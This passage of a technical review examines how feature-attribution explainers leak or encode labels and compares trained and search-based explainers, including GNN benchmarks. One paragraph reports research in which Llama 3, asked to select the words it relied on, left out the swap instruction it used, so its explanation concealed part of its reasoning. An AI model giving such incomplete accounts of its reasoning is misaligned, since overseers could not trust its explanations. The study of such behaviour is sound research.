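In a third test, two radiologists looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The ranking measures how plausible a selection looks to a doctor. It can expose a crude code, which tends to use senseless regions, but it is poor at detecting a missing control flow feature. EVAL-X's results on this data also suggest that L2X and BASE-X encode the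 answer. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. About half of the X-rays were in each class, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

### Label leakage without a trained selector

An explanation can also reveal too much without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines *class-dependent* methods, which produce a different explanation for each class the user asks about, such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM (a gradient method for images). These methods give low scores to evidence against the chosen class, so an explanation made of the top-scoring features leaves that evidence out.

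In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient's discharge notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The notes include the phrase "denies chest pain", and leaving "denies" out of the explanation makes the chance appear to be 80%. Suppose someone produces explanations for the outcomes that actually occurred. Patients who returned get explanations without "denies", and those who did not may get explanations without "chest pain". The explanations would then predict the outcome better than the complete notes do, which is possible only because the outcome influenced the choice of words. Jethani and colleagues call this *label leakage*.

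Using the model's predicted class instead of the true one prevents this on average, because the prediction contains no information beyond what is in the input. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. If a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death and the explainer highlights the parts of the patient's notes that support that prediction, a doctor who reads only those parts could miss evidence that the patient will survive.

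Jethani and colleagues propose *distribution-aware* methods, which score explanations by how close they keep the probabilities of all classes to their original values. One measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which INVASE also uses in its loss. For the patient with a 55% chance of returning, an explanation that implies 80% has a divergence of 0.16, and one that implies 50% has a divergence of 0.005. A method that only maximises the probability of the predicted class would choose the explanation that implies 80%.

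### A definition of encoding

These examples have something in common, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn into a formal definition. An explanation gives a reader two pieces of information: the values of the selected features, and the fact that the explainer selected those features and no others. It encodes if the second piece says something about the label that the first does not. In symbols, let $v$ be the set of selected features, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 when the explainer selects exactly $v$. The explanation encodes if, for some share of inputs greater than zero,

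$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a).$$

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three independent features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* is 0, the label equals *b* with probability 0.9. An explainer that shows *a* when *c* is 1, and *b* otherwise, always shows the feature that the label depends on, but its choice also encodes the value of *c*. Given only that *a* is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.70, because half of the time *a* has no influence. A reader who knows how the explainer chooses can infer from seeing *a* that *c* is 1, which raises the probability to 0.90.

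An explainer can encode the label only if the selected values don't determine which features it would select, and the selection adds information about the label beyond those values. An explainer that always shows *a* meets neither condition, so it cannot encode, although its explanations would often be useless.

The definition can also be used to test methods that evaluate explanations. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X is a *weak detector*, meaning that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. An explanation reaches that score only if its selected values alone predict the label as well as the full input does, so the choice of features adds no further information about the label. ROAR is not even a weak detector, because it can give an encoding explanation the top score.

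But a limit on the number of features shown can prevent an explainer from achieving the best possible score. In the three-feature example, showing *c* together with the feature it points to gives an EVAL-X score (the average log probability of the correct label) of −0.33. If the explainer may show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, while always showing *a* scores −0.61. An explainer that maximises the EVAL-X score under this limit will therefore choose the encoding explanation.

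REAL-X can omit a control flow feature, which is one that determines which other feature is relevant. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation, it chose the relevant feature and omitted the control flow feature for at least 80% of inputs. They also gave it images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label, "cat" or "dog". REAL-X could keep only one patch, and it always kept the picture that supplied the label. Training on random masks prevents arbitrary codes, such as a background pixel that stands for a digit, but it doesn't stop an explainer from omitting a control flow feature when the feature limit leaves no room for it.

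A *strong detector* would score every explanation that doesn't encode above every explanation that does. Puli and colleagues' proposal, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\;\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

The penalty measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. In the three-feature example it is 0.10, and Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20, so the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to −2.48. Always showing *a* has no penalty, so its score stays at −0.61. An explanation without encoding always scores at least as high as predicting without any features, which scores −0.69 here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

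The guarantee holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough, and a fainter code requires a larger $\alpha$. In practice, trained networks have to estimate both parts of the score, and a large $\alpha$ magnifies any error in estimating the penalty, so a score below the threshold could be a false alarm.

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test explanations from the language model Llama 3. Each film review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. Llama 3 had to predict the writer's opinion of the film and select every word it had used. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that showed whether to swap. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Llama 3 had not been trained jointly with a predictor for this task, so encoding can occur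 without joint training.

### Choosing features without seeing the rest

Leakage is impossible only if the hidden features don't influence which features the explainer selects. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* proves a version of this condition, in which the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features. This is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition because it also rules out *feature leakage*, in which the mask reveals hidden values. For instance, if irrelevant noise in feature 5 affects whether a selector keeps feature 2, the mask reveals something about feature 5 even if it reveals nothing about the label.

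A method called SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion) meets the condition by starting with every feature hidden and revealing features in stages. At each step, a network receives only the features revealed so far and decides whether to stop or reveal more. SUWR can never hide a feature again after revealing it. In the three-feature example, SUWR could learn to reveal *c* first, then *a* if *c* is 1 or *b* if *c* is 0, and then stop. The explanation has to include *c*, because SUWR could not have chosen between *a* and *b* without revealing it.

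This guarantee limits SUWR because its first choice is made without any information about the input. SUWR either begins with the same feature every time or draws one from a fixed distribution. That works for a medical record in which one test determines which others are useful, but less well for an image, where a tumour can appear anywhere. SUWR would have to reveal regions until it found the tumour, and every region it revealed would stay in the explanation.

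### Replacing hidden features with random values

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that joint training can cause leaks in more situations than the two lemmas cover. It studies *switch features*, which matter only through the range their value falls in. Suppose the quantity to predict is $a + b$ when the temperature is below 20 °C and $a - b$ otherwise. The second lemma doesn't apply, because both branches use *a* and *b*. But the selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on hot ones, so that the predictor learns to treat a missing temperature as a hot day. If 70% of days are hot, 70% of explanations can omit the temperature without any loss of accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a leak can always hide a switch feature as often as its most common range occurs. Their result covers numerical predictions and classification with any number of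 classes.

Their method, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but removes the visible gap. It replaces hidden features with random draws from the data, so the predictor cannot easily tell which values are real. The mask is soft, with a strength $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j\,x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the random replacement. Gradients can pass through this formula, so Hide&Seek doesn't need the noisy gradient estimates that INVASE relies on.

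On synthetic data with a switch feature that was equally likely to be positive or negative, INVASE identified the switch as important for about 51% of inputs, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. L2X identified it for about 58%, and Hide&Seek and REAL-X for 100% in the median run. Hide&Seek selected more irrelevant features on credit-card records, where features were strongly correlated. In the tasks with a switch feature, 28% to 39% of its selected features were irrelevant, compared with 3% to 4% on the independent synthetic features.

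A selector can encode the answer in its choice of mask, even if the mask is strictly on or off and the replacements come from the correct distribution given the selected values, because it chooses the mask after seeing the values it will hide. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible under these conditions because the predictor's inputs would look exactly like real ones, but their argument treats the mask as fixed.

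Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an irrelevant feature that is independent of all the others and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For class A, the selector keeps the feature when it is 1 and hides it when it is 0. For class B, it does the reverse. Since a random value replaces each hidden one, the predictor receives a 1 for 75% of inputs in class A and for 25% in class B. It can therefore guess the class correctly three times out of four from this feature alone. With nine such features, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time.

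When Ellinson and colleagues test another way of drawing replacements, they acknowledge that the mask depends on the data, but they don't acknowledge this in their argument for the guarantee. With nine irrelevant features, the code keeps 4.5 of them on average, so the size penalty would discourage it when only a few features matter, as in their synthetic data. The penalty might not discourage it for images, where an ordinary explanation may need dozens of pixels.

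### Whether search can encode

Under the formal definition, an explainer encodes if its choice of features reveals something about the label that the values of those features do not. A search that uses the whole input to choose features can therefore encode, even if it has no weights. One of Puli and colleagues' examples of encoding has no trained selector. It takes the prediction for the full input and returns the single feature that, on its own, most strongly supports the predicted class. On the images of cats and dogs, it had a STRIPE-X score of −1.30, well below the threshold.

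The same rule encodes in the three-feature example. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, and the target model outputs the true probabilities, even for partial inputs. It gives label 1 a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.70 from *a* alone, 0.30 from *b* alone and 0.50 from *c* alone. The search returns *a*. It returns "*a* is 1" only when the model predicts label 1 from the full input, so a reader who knows the search rule can raise the probability of label 1 from 0.70 to 0.90. The explanation still omits *c*, although without *c* the model's output would give no reason to choose *a* over *b*.

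SubgraphX, MatchExplainer and EiG-Search also use the target model's output on the full graph before choosing a subgraph. By the strict condition that SUWR satisfies, each of them leaks unless its choice happens not to depend on the parts of the graph it leaves out. A chemist who examined a whole molecule before pointing to one group would also leak by this condition.

A search cannot develop an arbitrary code, though, because the target model's weights stay fixed. The search can select a background pixel only if the target model already responds to it, which can happen on out-of-distribution inputs. The same is true of PGExplainer, which trains its selector against a fixed GNN. Arbitrary codes become possible when the model that scores the explainer's masks is also trained on them, which both search-based and trained explainers can avoid. Both kinds can still overstate the predicted class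 or omit control flow features.

Fidelity scores don't expose such an omission. In the three-feature example, the explanation "*a* is 1" has a Fidelity− of 0.20. Removing *a* lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, so Fidelity+ is 0.40. Both scores suggest a reasonable explanation, even though *c* is missing. A more direct test is to change an omitted feature and run the explainer again. If *c* changes from 1 to 0, the search returns *b* instead of *a*, although *a* and *b* are unchanged, so the choice must have depended on something outside the explanation. The test works on any explainer, trained or not, as long as the altered input is realistic. In a molecule, for example, replacing an omitted chlorine atom with hydrogen gives another valid molecule, while deleting the chlorine leaves a broken bond.

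## Speed against accuracy when explanations are predicted

Training an explainer takes a lot of computation once, after which each explanation takes very little. Researchers call this *amortisation*. Search needs no preparation but takes longer every time. Suppose training takes $T$ seconds, and each explanation takes $t_{\text{search}}$ seconds by search or $t_{\text{net}}$ seconds with the trained network. The two methods take the same total time after

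$$N^* = \frac{T}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{net}}}$$

explanations. Below this break-even point search is faster overall, and above it the trained explainer is.

Wu and colleagues measured all three times for PGExplainer and their own MatchExplainer on an A100 graphics processor:

| Dataset | PGExplainer, training | PGExplainer, per graph | MatchExplainer, per graph | Break-even | Graphs implied by MatchExplainer's total |
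|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 186.3 s | 0.056 s | 0.485 s | 434 | 401 |
| VG-5 (photographs) | 286.3 s | 0.094 s | 0.732 s | 449 | 246 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,154.1 s | 0.025 s | 0.682 s | 1,757 | 979 |
| BA-3Motif (synthetic) | 112.4 s | 0.020 s | 7.687 s | 15 | 29 |

The last column divides MatchExplainer's reported total time by its time per graph, which gives the number of graphs explained. Wu and colleagues conclude that MatchExplainer takes the least total time on the first three datasets, which is true because they explained fewer graphs than the break-even point on each. On MUTAG, explaining about 400 molecules took MatchExplainer 194.6 seconds and PGExplainer 208.6. For the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, MatchExplainer would need 35 minutes and PGExplainer 7, including training. Wu and colleagues also suggest that MatchExplainer is suitable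 for large-scale deployment because it needs no training, but training saves more time as the number of graphs grows.

MatchExplainer's times for BA-3Motif are inconsistent. At 7.687 seconds per graph, its total of 224.7 seconds would cover only 29 graphs, but the totals for the other methods imply about 400, which would take MatchExplainer 51 minutes at that speed. If the total is right and the time per graph is wrong, each graph took about 0.56 seconds and the break-even point is 207 graphs rather than 15. PGExplainer is faster for 400 graphs in both cases.

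The break-even point also depends on the settings. Wu and colleagues trained PGExplainer for 10 passes over the data, while its developers used 30. With 30 passes, the break-even point on MUTAG would rise to about 1,300 molecules if training time grows in proportion. MatchExplainer's time grows with the number of reference graphs, and Wu and colleagues used a tenth of them on MNIST. With all the reference graphs, each digit would take about 6.8 seconds and the break-even point would fall to about 170 digits.

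Akkas and Azad timed PGExplainer against GNNShap, their training-free method, on an older Titan RTX GPU. With GNNShap using 10,000 samples per explanation, PGExplainer has to explain 174 nodes on a graph of Facebook pages, or 358 on Cora, before its faster explanations make up for its training time. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, it has to explain about 14,800 of the 18,333 nodes, or four fifths. PGExplainer took 1,832 seconds to train on that network, compared with 26 seconds on the Facebook graph.

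Training an explainer saves time almost immediately when the alternative is SubgraphX. Akkas and Azad report that SubgraphX took more than 6,000 seconds to explain 15 nodes of Cora, each with fewer than 50 edges. That is over 400 seconds per node, while PGExplainer trained on Cora in 22.5 seconds. Training may never save time compared with EiG-Search, which needs 57 GNN runs for a graph of 20 edges. At one millisecond per run, that would take 0.057 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.056 seconds per molecule in the table above. This comparison is rough because the time per run is assumed.

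Model runs are easier to count for FastSHAP. With 32 subsets of features per input, one training pass over 10,000 inputs needs 320,000 runs of the surrogate. Kernel SHAP could explain 39 inputs with that many runs, at 8,192 runs each. FastSHAP needs many passes, and the surrogate must also be trained, so FastSHAP probably saves computation only after thousands of explanations. Those explanations must all be for one version of the target model, because the explainer has to be trained again after each update.

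### Three sources of error in a predicted explanation

A network that predicts Shapley values may return the wrong ones. Let $\phi(x)$ be the exact values for input $x$, $\phi_{\hat\theta}(x)$ the trained network's output, and $\phi_{\theta^*}(x)$ the output of the best possible network of the same design, meaning the one with the lowest average error on typical inputs. The error then has two parts:

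$$\phi_{\hat\theta}(x) - \phi(x) = \underbrace{\phi_{\hat\theta}(x) - \phi_{\theta^*}(x)}_{\text{imperfect training}} + \underbrace{\phi_{\theta^*}(x) - \phi(x)}_{\text{limited capacity}}.$$

Both parts can be much larger on inputs unlike the training set, because training does nothing to reduce errors there.

For example, suppose a target model multiplies two features, each 0 or 1, and treats a hidden feature as 0. The Shapley value of each feature is half the product, so it is 0.5 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the explainer is linear and all four inputs are equally common, its best fit is $-0.125 + 0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2$, which is off by 0.125 on every input, and more training data would not reduce this error.

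A more flexible network could represent the product exactly. But if the two features were never both 1 in the training set, every correct value would be 0, and the network could learn to always output 0. It would make no errors in training but be off by 0.5 on the one input missing from that set. Imperfect training covers the more ordinary problems, such as too few examples or training steps.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, measured the total error on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained an explainer on 2,000 inputs and compared its output on other inputs with Kernel SHAP's. For tables they ran Kernel SHAP until it converged, and for texts they used more than 8,000 model runs per text. The mean squared error was 0.014 on census records, 0.032 on data about news articles, 0.032 on texts from Toxigen (a dataset for detecting toxic language) and 0.11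 on Yelp reviews. FastSHAP predicts the same kind of values but trains on a different loss, so its errors may differ.

Squared errors are hard to interpret without knowing how large the values are, but the trained explainer clearly ranked the words in the Yelp reviews poorly. Its ranking had a correlation of about 0.2 with the Kernel SHAP ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one review that the target model classified as negative, Kernel SHAP highlighted "not amazing", while the trained explainer highlighted "Better than" instead. The explainers for text were linear functions of the model's word embeddings, so limited capacity may partly explain the poor ranking.

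### Sampling error shrinks with more computation

A Shapley estimate from a short sampling run is also inaccurate, but the user can improve it by sampling longer. One standard method averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. With $m$ orders and $d$ features, this takes $md + 1$ model runs. In the two-feature example from the introduction, feature *a* adds 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the order, and its exact value is 0.5. The estimate has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The error is 0.029 after 12 orders and 0.003 after 1,200.

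If a trained network predicts 0.46 for the same feature, running it again gives the same value. The spread of the sampled contributions gives an estimate of the sampling error, but the network's prediction comes with no indication of how far off it is.

Eventually, extra samples make little practical difference. Akkas and Azad increased GNNShap's samples on Cora from 10,000 to 50,000, which raised the time for 100 nodes from 6.7 to 22.6 seconds and left the average Fidelity+ at 0.206. More computation also doesn't help with errors built into the search procedure, such as the low rank that EiG-Search may give to bonds in redundant nitro groups.

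Sampling can be less accurate than prediction when it uses few samples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP with 32 model runs had a larger error than the trained network on the news data, which have 58 features. On Toxigen, sampling with 12 orders also had a larger error than the network, even though the network had learned from explanations produced the same way.

### Training on noisy estimates

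A network can be more accurate than its training examples if their errors are random. Covert and colleagues (2024) use this in *stochastic amortization*, which trains an explainer on cheap, noisy Shapley estimates. Suppose each estimate equals the exact value plus noise $\varepsilon$ that averages zero for every input. Then the expected training loss of an explainer $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - (\phi(x) + \varepsilon)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \phi(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2.$$

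The last term doesn't depend on the explainer, so the explainer that best fits the noisy estimates is also closest to the exact values. For feature *a*, a single random order gives 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the exact value, 0.5, has the lowest average squared distance from these estimates.

The noise in the estimates must average zero. If the estimates were always too high, the network would learn to predict values that are too high. Noisier estimates also require more training examples, because a network trained on only a few may fit the noise.

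Even these quick estimates take many model runs. The census data have 12 features, so sampling 12 orders takes 145 runs per input, or 290,000 for 2,000 training inputs. If predicting an explanation takes about as much compute as one run, it saves 144 runs per input compared with sampling. The savings would then offset the preparation after about 2,014 inputs, roughly the size of the training set. Using a single order per input would reduce the preparation to 26,000 runs but make the estimates noisier.

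As with FastSHAP, training on unbiased estimates gives exact Shapley values only with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. It does not bound the error of any particular predicted explanation.

### Refining only the doubtful predictions

The method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues uses a trained explainer for most inputs and extra computation for the rest. It estimates how unreliable each prediction is and samples the target model only where the estimate is high. They tested two ways of making this estimate:

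- *Deep uncertainty* trains the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measures how much the 20 outputs vary.
- *Learned uncertainty* trains another network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled explanation.

Deep uncertainty misses errors that all 20 explainers share. In the example with the product of two features, 20 linear explainers fitted to the same data would agree perfectly, but all would be off by 0.125. Learned uncertainty can detect such errors, but the difference it learns to predict includes sampling noise, so it may flag an accurate prediction because the sampled explanation was noisy. Like the explainer, it is also a neural network that may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

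The user decides what share of inputs, $\alpha$, should keep the plain prediction. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs determines the uncertainty threshold that produces this share. For an input above the threshold, the method samples an explanation and combines it with the prediction:

$$\lambda\,\phi_{\text{net}}(x) + (1 - \lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sample}}(x).$$

Combining the network's prediction with a sampled explanation can give a smaller error than using either alone. Let $A$ be the mean squared error of the network and $M$ that of the sampled explanation. If the sampling noise averages zero and is independent of the network's error, the best weight for the network's prediction is $\lambda = M/(A+M)$, and the combined error is $AM/(A+M)$, which is smaller than both $A$ and $M$. With $A = 0.03$ and $M = 0.06$, for example, the network gets two thirds of the weight and the error falls to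 0.02. On the news data and Toxigen, the sampled explanations were less accurate than the network. Replacing the doubtful predictions with sampled explanations increased the error there, while combining the two reduced it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit $\lambda$ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Exact Shapley values take too much computation, so they use a second sampled explanation instead. They prove that the fitted weight is probably close to the best one if the second explanation is close to the exact values. In their experiments, the second explanation came from 12 orders. On Toxigen it was less accurate than the network, so the theorem gives little assurance there. The weight may still be about right, because independent noise in the second explanation tends to cancel out over many inputs.

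The estimates identified the better predictions. For the half of the inputs rated most reliable, the mean squared error was below 0.003 on the census data, compared with 0.014 overall, and below 0.007 on Toxigen, compared with 0.032 overall. The difference was smaller on the news data, where the error was 0.025 for that half and 0.032 overall. Refining a fifth of the Yelp explanations raised the average rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3, which is still low. On Toxigen, the full method had a lower error with about 1,000 model runs than sampling 50 orders did with about 6,000.

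The method lets the user set the average amount of computation. If sampling takes $n$ runs and the user can afford an average of $B$ runs per input, the share that keeps the plain prediction should be at least

$$\alpha = \frac{n + 1 - B}{n}.$$

For the census data, $n$ is 145, so an average of 30 runs lets the method refine 20% of the predictions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite earlier work on selective prediction for a guarantee on the average error of the accepted predictions. The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration set, and even then an individual prediction below the threshold can be badly wrong.

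### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, present a method that selects enough of the image to preserve the classifier's prediction with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. It doesn't check whether the scores are close to Shapley values. The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past examples and guarantees how often new examples will fall on the right side of it.

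The method works with any explainer that scores the parts of an image. For each image $x_i$ in a calibration set, it finds the highest score threshold at which the remaining parts still get the original class:

$$\sigma_i = \sup\big\{\tau : \arg\max h(S_{i,\tau}) = \arg\max h(x_i)\big\}.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, and $S_{i,\tau}$ keeps the parts that score at least $\tau$ and replaces the rest with a fixed baseline value. The method then chooses a common threshold that is no higher than $\sigma_i$ for about 95% of the calibration images. For a new image, it returns every part that scores above the common threshold, without running the classifier again.

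Alkhatib and Lowry tested this with FastSHAP and four other explainers on six image datasets. At the 95% setting, the parts selected using FastSHAP should have preserved the class for at least about 95% of test images. When the method selected individual pixels, the rate was lower than that on five of the six datasets, and as low as 84.8% on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Chance is unlikely to explain the Imagenette result, because that dataset had 2,924 calibration images and 1,001 test images. Selecting *superpixels*, small regions of similar pixels, worked better, with rates between 90.5% and 97.0%.

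A gap in the proof may explain the shortfall. The proof assumes that an image that keeps its class at one threshold also keeps it at every lower one. Lower thresholds leave more of the image visible, and the added parts can be evidence for another class. For example, a classifier might predict "dog" from the top tenth of an image's pixels, "cat" from the top fifth and "dog" again from the whole image. If the common threshold keeps the top fifth, the proof counts this image as a success, although the selected pixels give the wrong class. The proof establishes how often a new image's own threshold $\sigma$ will be below the common one, not how often the class changes.

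An explainer could easily meet even a valid guarantee by selecting almost the whole image. One with random scores might have to, so the size of the selection indicates how useful the scores are. With superpixels at the 95% setting, FastSHAP needed an average of 24% of each image on a dataset of ten kinds of animal, and Kernel SHAP needed 95%. Kernel SHAP probably did so badly because images have so many pixels that a short run produces very noisy scores.

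On Flowers 102, FastSHAP also needed 95% of the image, while a gradient method that requires no training needed 79%. Flowers 102 had the fewest training images of the six datasets, only 1,020, or ten for each kind of flower. Too little training data may have made FastSHAP's scores inaccurate, although the large number of classes could also have made the task harder.

A higher confidence setting also requires a larger selection. On the animal dataset, FastSHAP's average selection grew from 14% of the image at the 85% setting to 49% at the 99% setting. The user can instead start a search from the trained explainer's scores, checking each selection with the classifier and, if the class has changed, adding the next-highest-scoring parts until the original class returns.

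## Which kind scores better on faithfulness and stability

MatchExplainer beat all six explainers that Wu and colleagues compared it with on all four datasets. Their main score, ACC-AUC, is the share of graphs for which the explanation alone gets the original label, averaged over ten explanation sizes from a tenth of the graph to the whole graph. Among the trained explainers, ReFine scored highest. It learns from many graphs and then fine-tunes its network on each graph it explains.

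| Explainer | Kind | MUTAG | VG-5 | MNIST | BA-3Motif | BA-3Motif, recall of the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchExplainer | search | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.938 | 0.634 | 0.305 |
| ReFine | trained | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.297 |
| PGExplainer | trained | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.504 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| GNNExplainer | fitted to one input | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.535 | 0.528 | 0.157 |
| PGM-Explainer | fitted to one input | 0.714 | 0.792 | 0.615 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
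| Grad-CAM | gradient | 0.786 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.533 | 0.212 |
| SA | gradient | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.243 |

Much of this lead may come from MatchExplainer's label check, because explanations that keep the label raise ACC-AUC. MatchExplainer fails only when no candidate passes the check, while PGExplainer gets one attempt per graph. If a random subgraph kept the label 30% of the time, an explainer that returned one random subgraph would score 0.30. An explainer that drew ten independently and returned one that passed would score 0.97, without doing anything to identify the parts that matter.

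Wu and colleagues' table has no such control, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from matching graphs and how much from making many tries. A user could also give PGExplainer many tries by sampling a few dozen masks from its edge probabilities and keeping one that passes. Still, a user who only wants a subgraph that is enough for the prediction gets one from MatchExplainer almost every time.

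Another weakness of the comparison is that MatchExplainer and the other explainers may have explained different GNNs. Wu and colleagues copied the scores of GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and ReFine from the paper that introduced ReFine, and reran only ReFine on BA-3Motif, but they also describe training GNNs of their own. Some GNNs handle fragments of a graph better than others, and that alone can raise or lower every explainer's score.

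Recall of the planted motifs is a fairer test, because MatchExplainer doesn't check its candidates for them. Its lead nearly disappears on this measure. MatchExplainer recovered 0.305 of the motif on average, ReFine 0.297 and PGExplainer 0.293. These figures count only the top five parts of each graph, and many motifs are larger than that, so even a perfect explainer would score below 1.

The table also contradicts the paper's claim that researchers favour non-parametric methods less because these methods perform much worse. Grad-CAM, which needs no training, beat PGExplainer on MUTAG, VG-5 and MNIST, and came within 0.005 of ReFine on VG-5. PGExplainer's 0.631 on MUTAG is close to the 0.55 that any explainer would score if the two classes were equally common and the GNN gave every fragment smaller than the whole graph the same label. That floor is above 0.5 because one of the ten sizes is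 the whole graph, where every explainer scores 1.

### Choosing an explanation by the score that judges it

Lu and colleagues compared EiG-Search with nine other explainers on molecules and synthetic graphs, and EiG-Search scored highest on every dataset. The score was Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, which EiG-Search maximises when it chooses how many edges to return, whereas the other explainers had to return explanations of a fixed size. In the earlier five-edge example, the top two edges scored 0.65 and the top three scored 0.89, so an explainer with the same ranking but a limit of two edges would have scored 0.24 lower than EiG-Search.

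Lu and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave the same search over sizes to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and three gradient methods, and tested them again on three of the datasets. All five improved, but EiG-Search stayed ahead, so choosing the size explains only part of its lead, and the rest must come from how it ranks edges. That ranking also resembles the test, because the drop in probability when one edge is removed is that edge's Fidelity+.

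Trained explainers also optimise objectives similar to the score. PGExplainer's loss compares the GNN's prediction on the weighted graph with its original prediction, much as Fidelity− does. But EiG-Search optimises on the graph it is explaining, using whole edges, while PGExplainer is optimised beforehand on other graphs, using soft weights. An explainer that can measure its score before returning an explanation should do better on that score.

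Another of Lu and colleagues' tests doesn't use fidelity. It measures how well the edge scores pick out planted motifs in three synthetic graphs, by the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge outside the motifs. (This is the AUC, the area under a standard curve for classifiers.)

| Explainer | Kind | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EiG-Search | search | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.947 |
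| RCExplainer | trained | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| DEGREE | training-free | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.935 |
| RG-Explainer | trained | 0.985 | 0.919 | 0.787 |
| PGExplainer | trained | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.907 |
| GNNExplainer | fitted to one input | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.875 |

RCExplainer is a trained explainer that looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction. It tied with EiG-Search on the first two datasets and clearly beat it on Tree-Grid, where the motifs are grids of nine nodes. A grid contains several overlapping squares, so removing a single edge may hardly affect the GNN. That would fit EiG-Search's weakness with duplicated evidence, although Lu and colleagues don't investigate it. They took the other explainers' scores from the original papers, so these numbers also come from different GNNs. RCExplainer's accuracy requires long training, which took 21 hours on the Mutagenicity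 data.

### PGExplainer's original results and later tests

When Luo and colleagues introduced PGExplainer, they reported that it beat the best existing method by up to 13.0% on node classification and 24.7% on graph classification. These are relative gains in AUC, and PGExplainer's scores are averages over ten runs. The 13.0% matches the BA-Community column above, where PGExplainer scores 0.945 and GNNExplainer 0.836.

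AUC measures how well an explanation matches the motif that researchers consider correct. For molecules, Luo and colleagues used the nitro and amino groups as the correct motifs and left out harmless molecules, which have no agreed motif. Later tests with similar measures support their results. On BA-3Motif, PGExplainer's recall was 0.293, nearly twice GNNExplainer's 0.157.

The order often reverses when explainers are scored on how well they preserve the GNN's prediction. GNNExplainer has a higher ACC-AUC than PGExplainer on MUTAG, VG-5 and MNIST, with a gap of 0.264 on MUTAG. Lu and colleagues found that PGExplainer's fidelity was very good on one molecule dataset, NCI1, but the worst of all the explainers on MUTAG. Kosan and colleagues compared three trained explainers on graphs held out from training and found that PGExplainer was consistently the weakest on sufficiency. They used a reimplementation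 of PGExplainer rather than Luo and colleagues' own code, which might account for some of the difference.

An example in Luo and colleagues' paper may explain why the two measures disagree. For one mutagenic molecule, PGExplainer returned both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and part of a nitro group. A chemist would prefer PGExplainer's answer. But a GNN trained only on whole molecules might respond more normally to a ring with something attached than to two detached nitro groups, even if the ring doesn't distinguish mutagenic molecules from non-mutagenic ones.

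The claim about speed held up better. Luo and colleagues reported explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer's, not counting the time to train the selector. On Mutagenicity, Lu and colleagues reported 0.03 seconds for the trained explainer and 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer, a factor of 48.

### GNNX-BENCH finds no overall winner

The benchmark GNNX-BENCH is more independent because Kosan and colleagues did not build it to promote a new explainer. It covers seven explainers that look for a subgraph sufficient for the prediction. Four are trained (PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, GEM and RCExplainer), two fit a mask to each input (GNNExplainer and CF²), and one uses search (SubgraphX).

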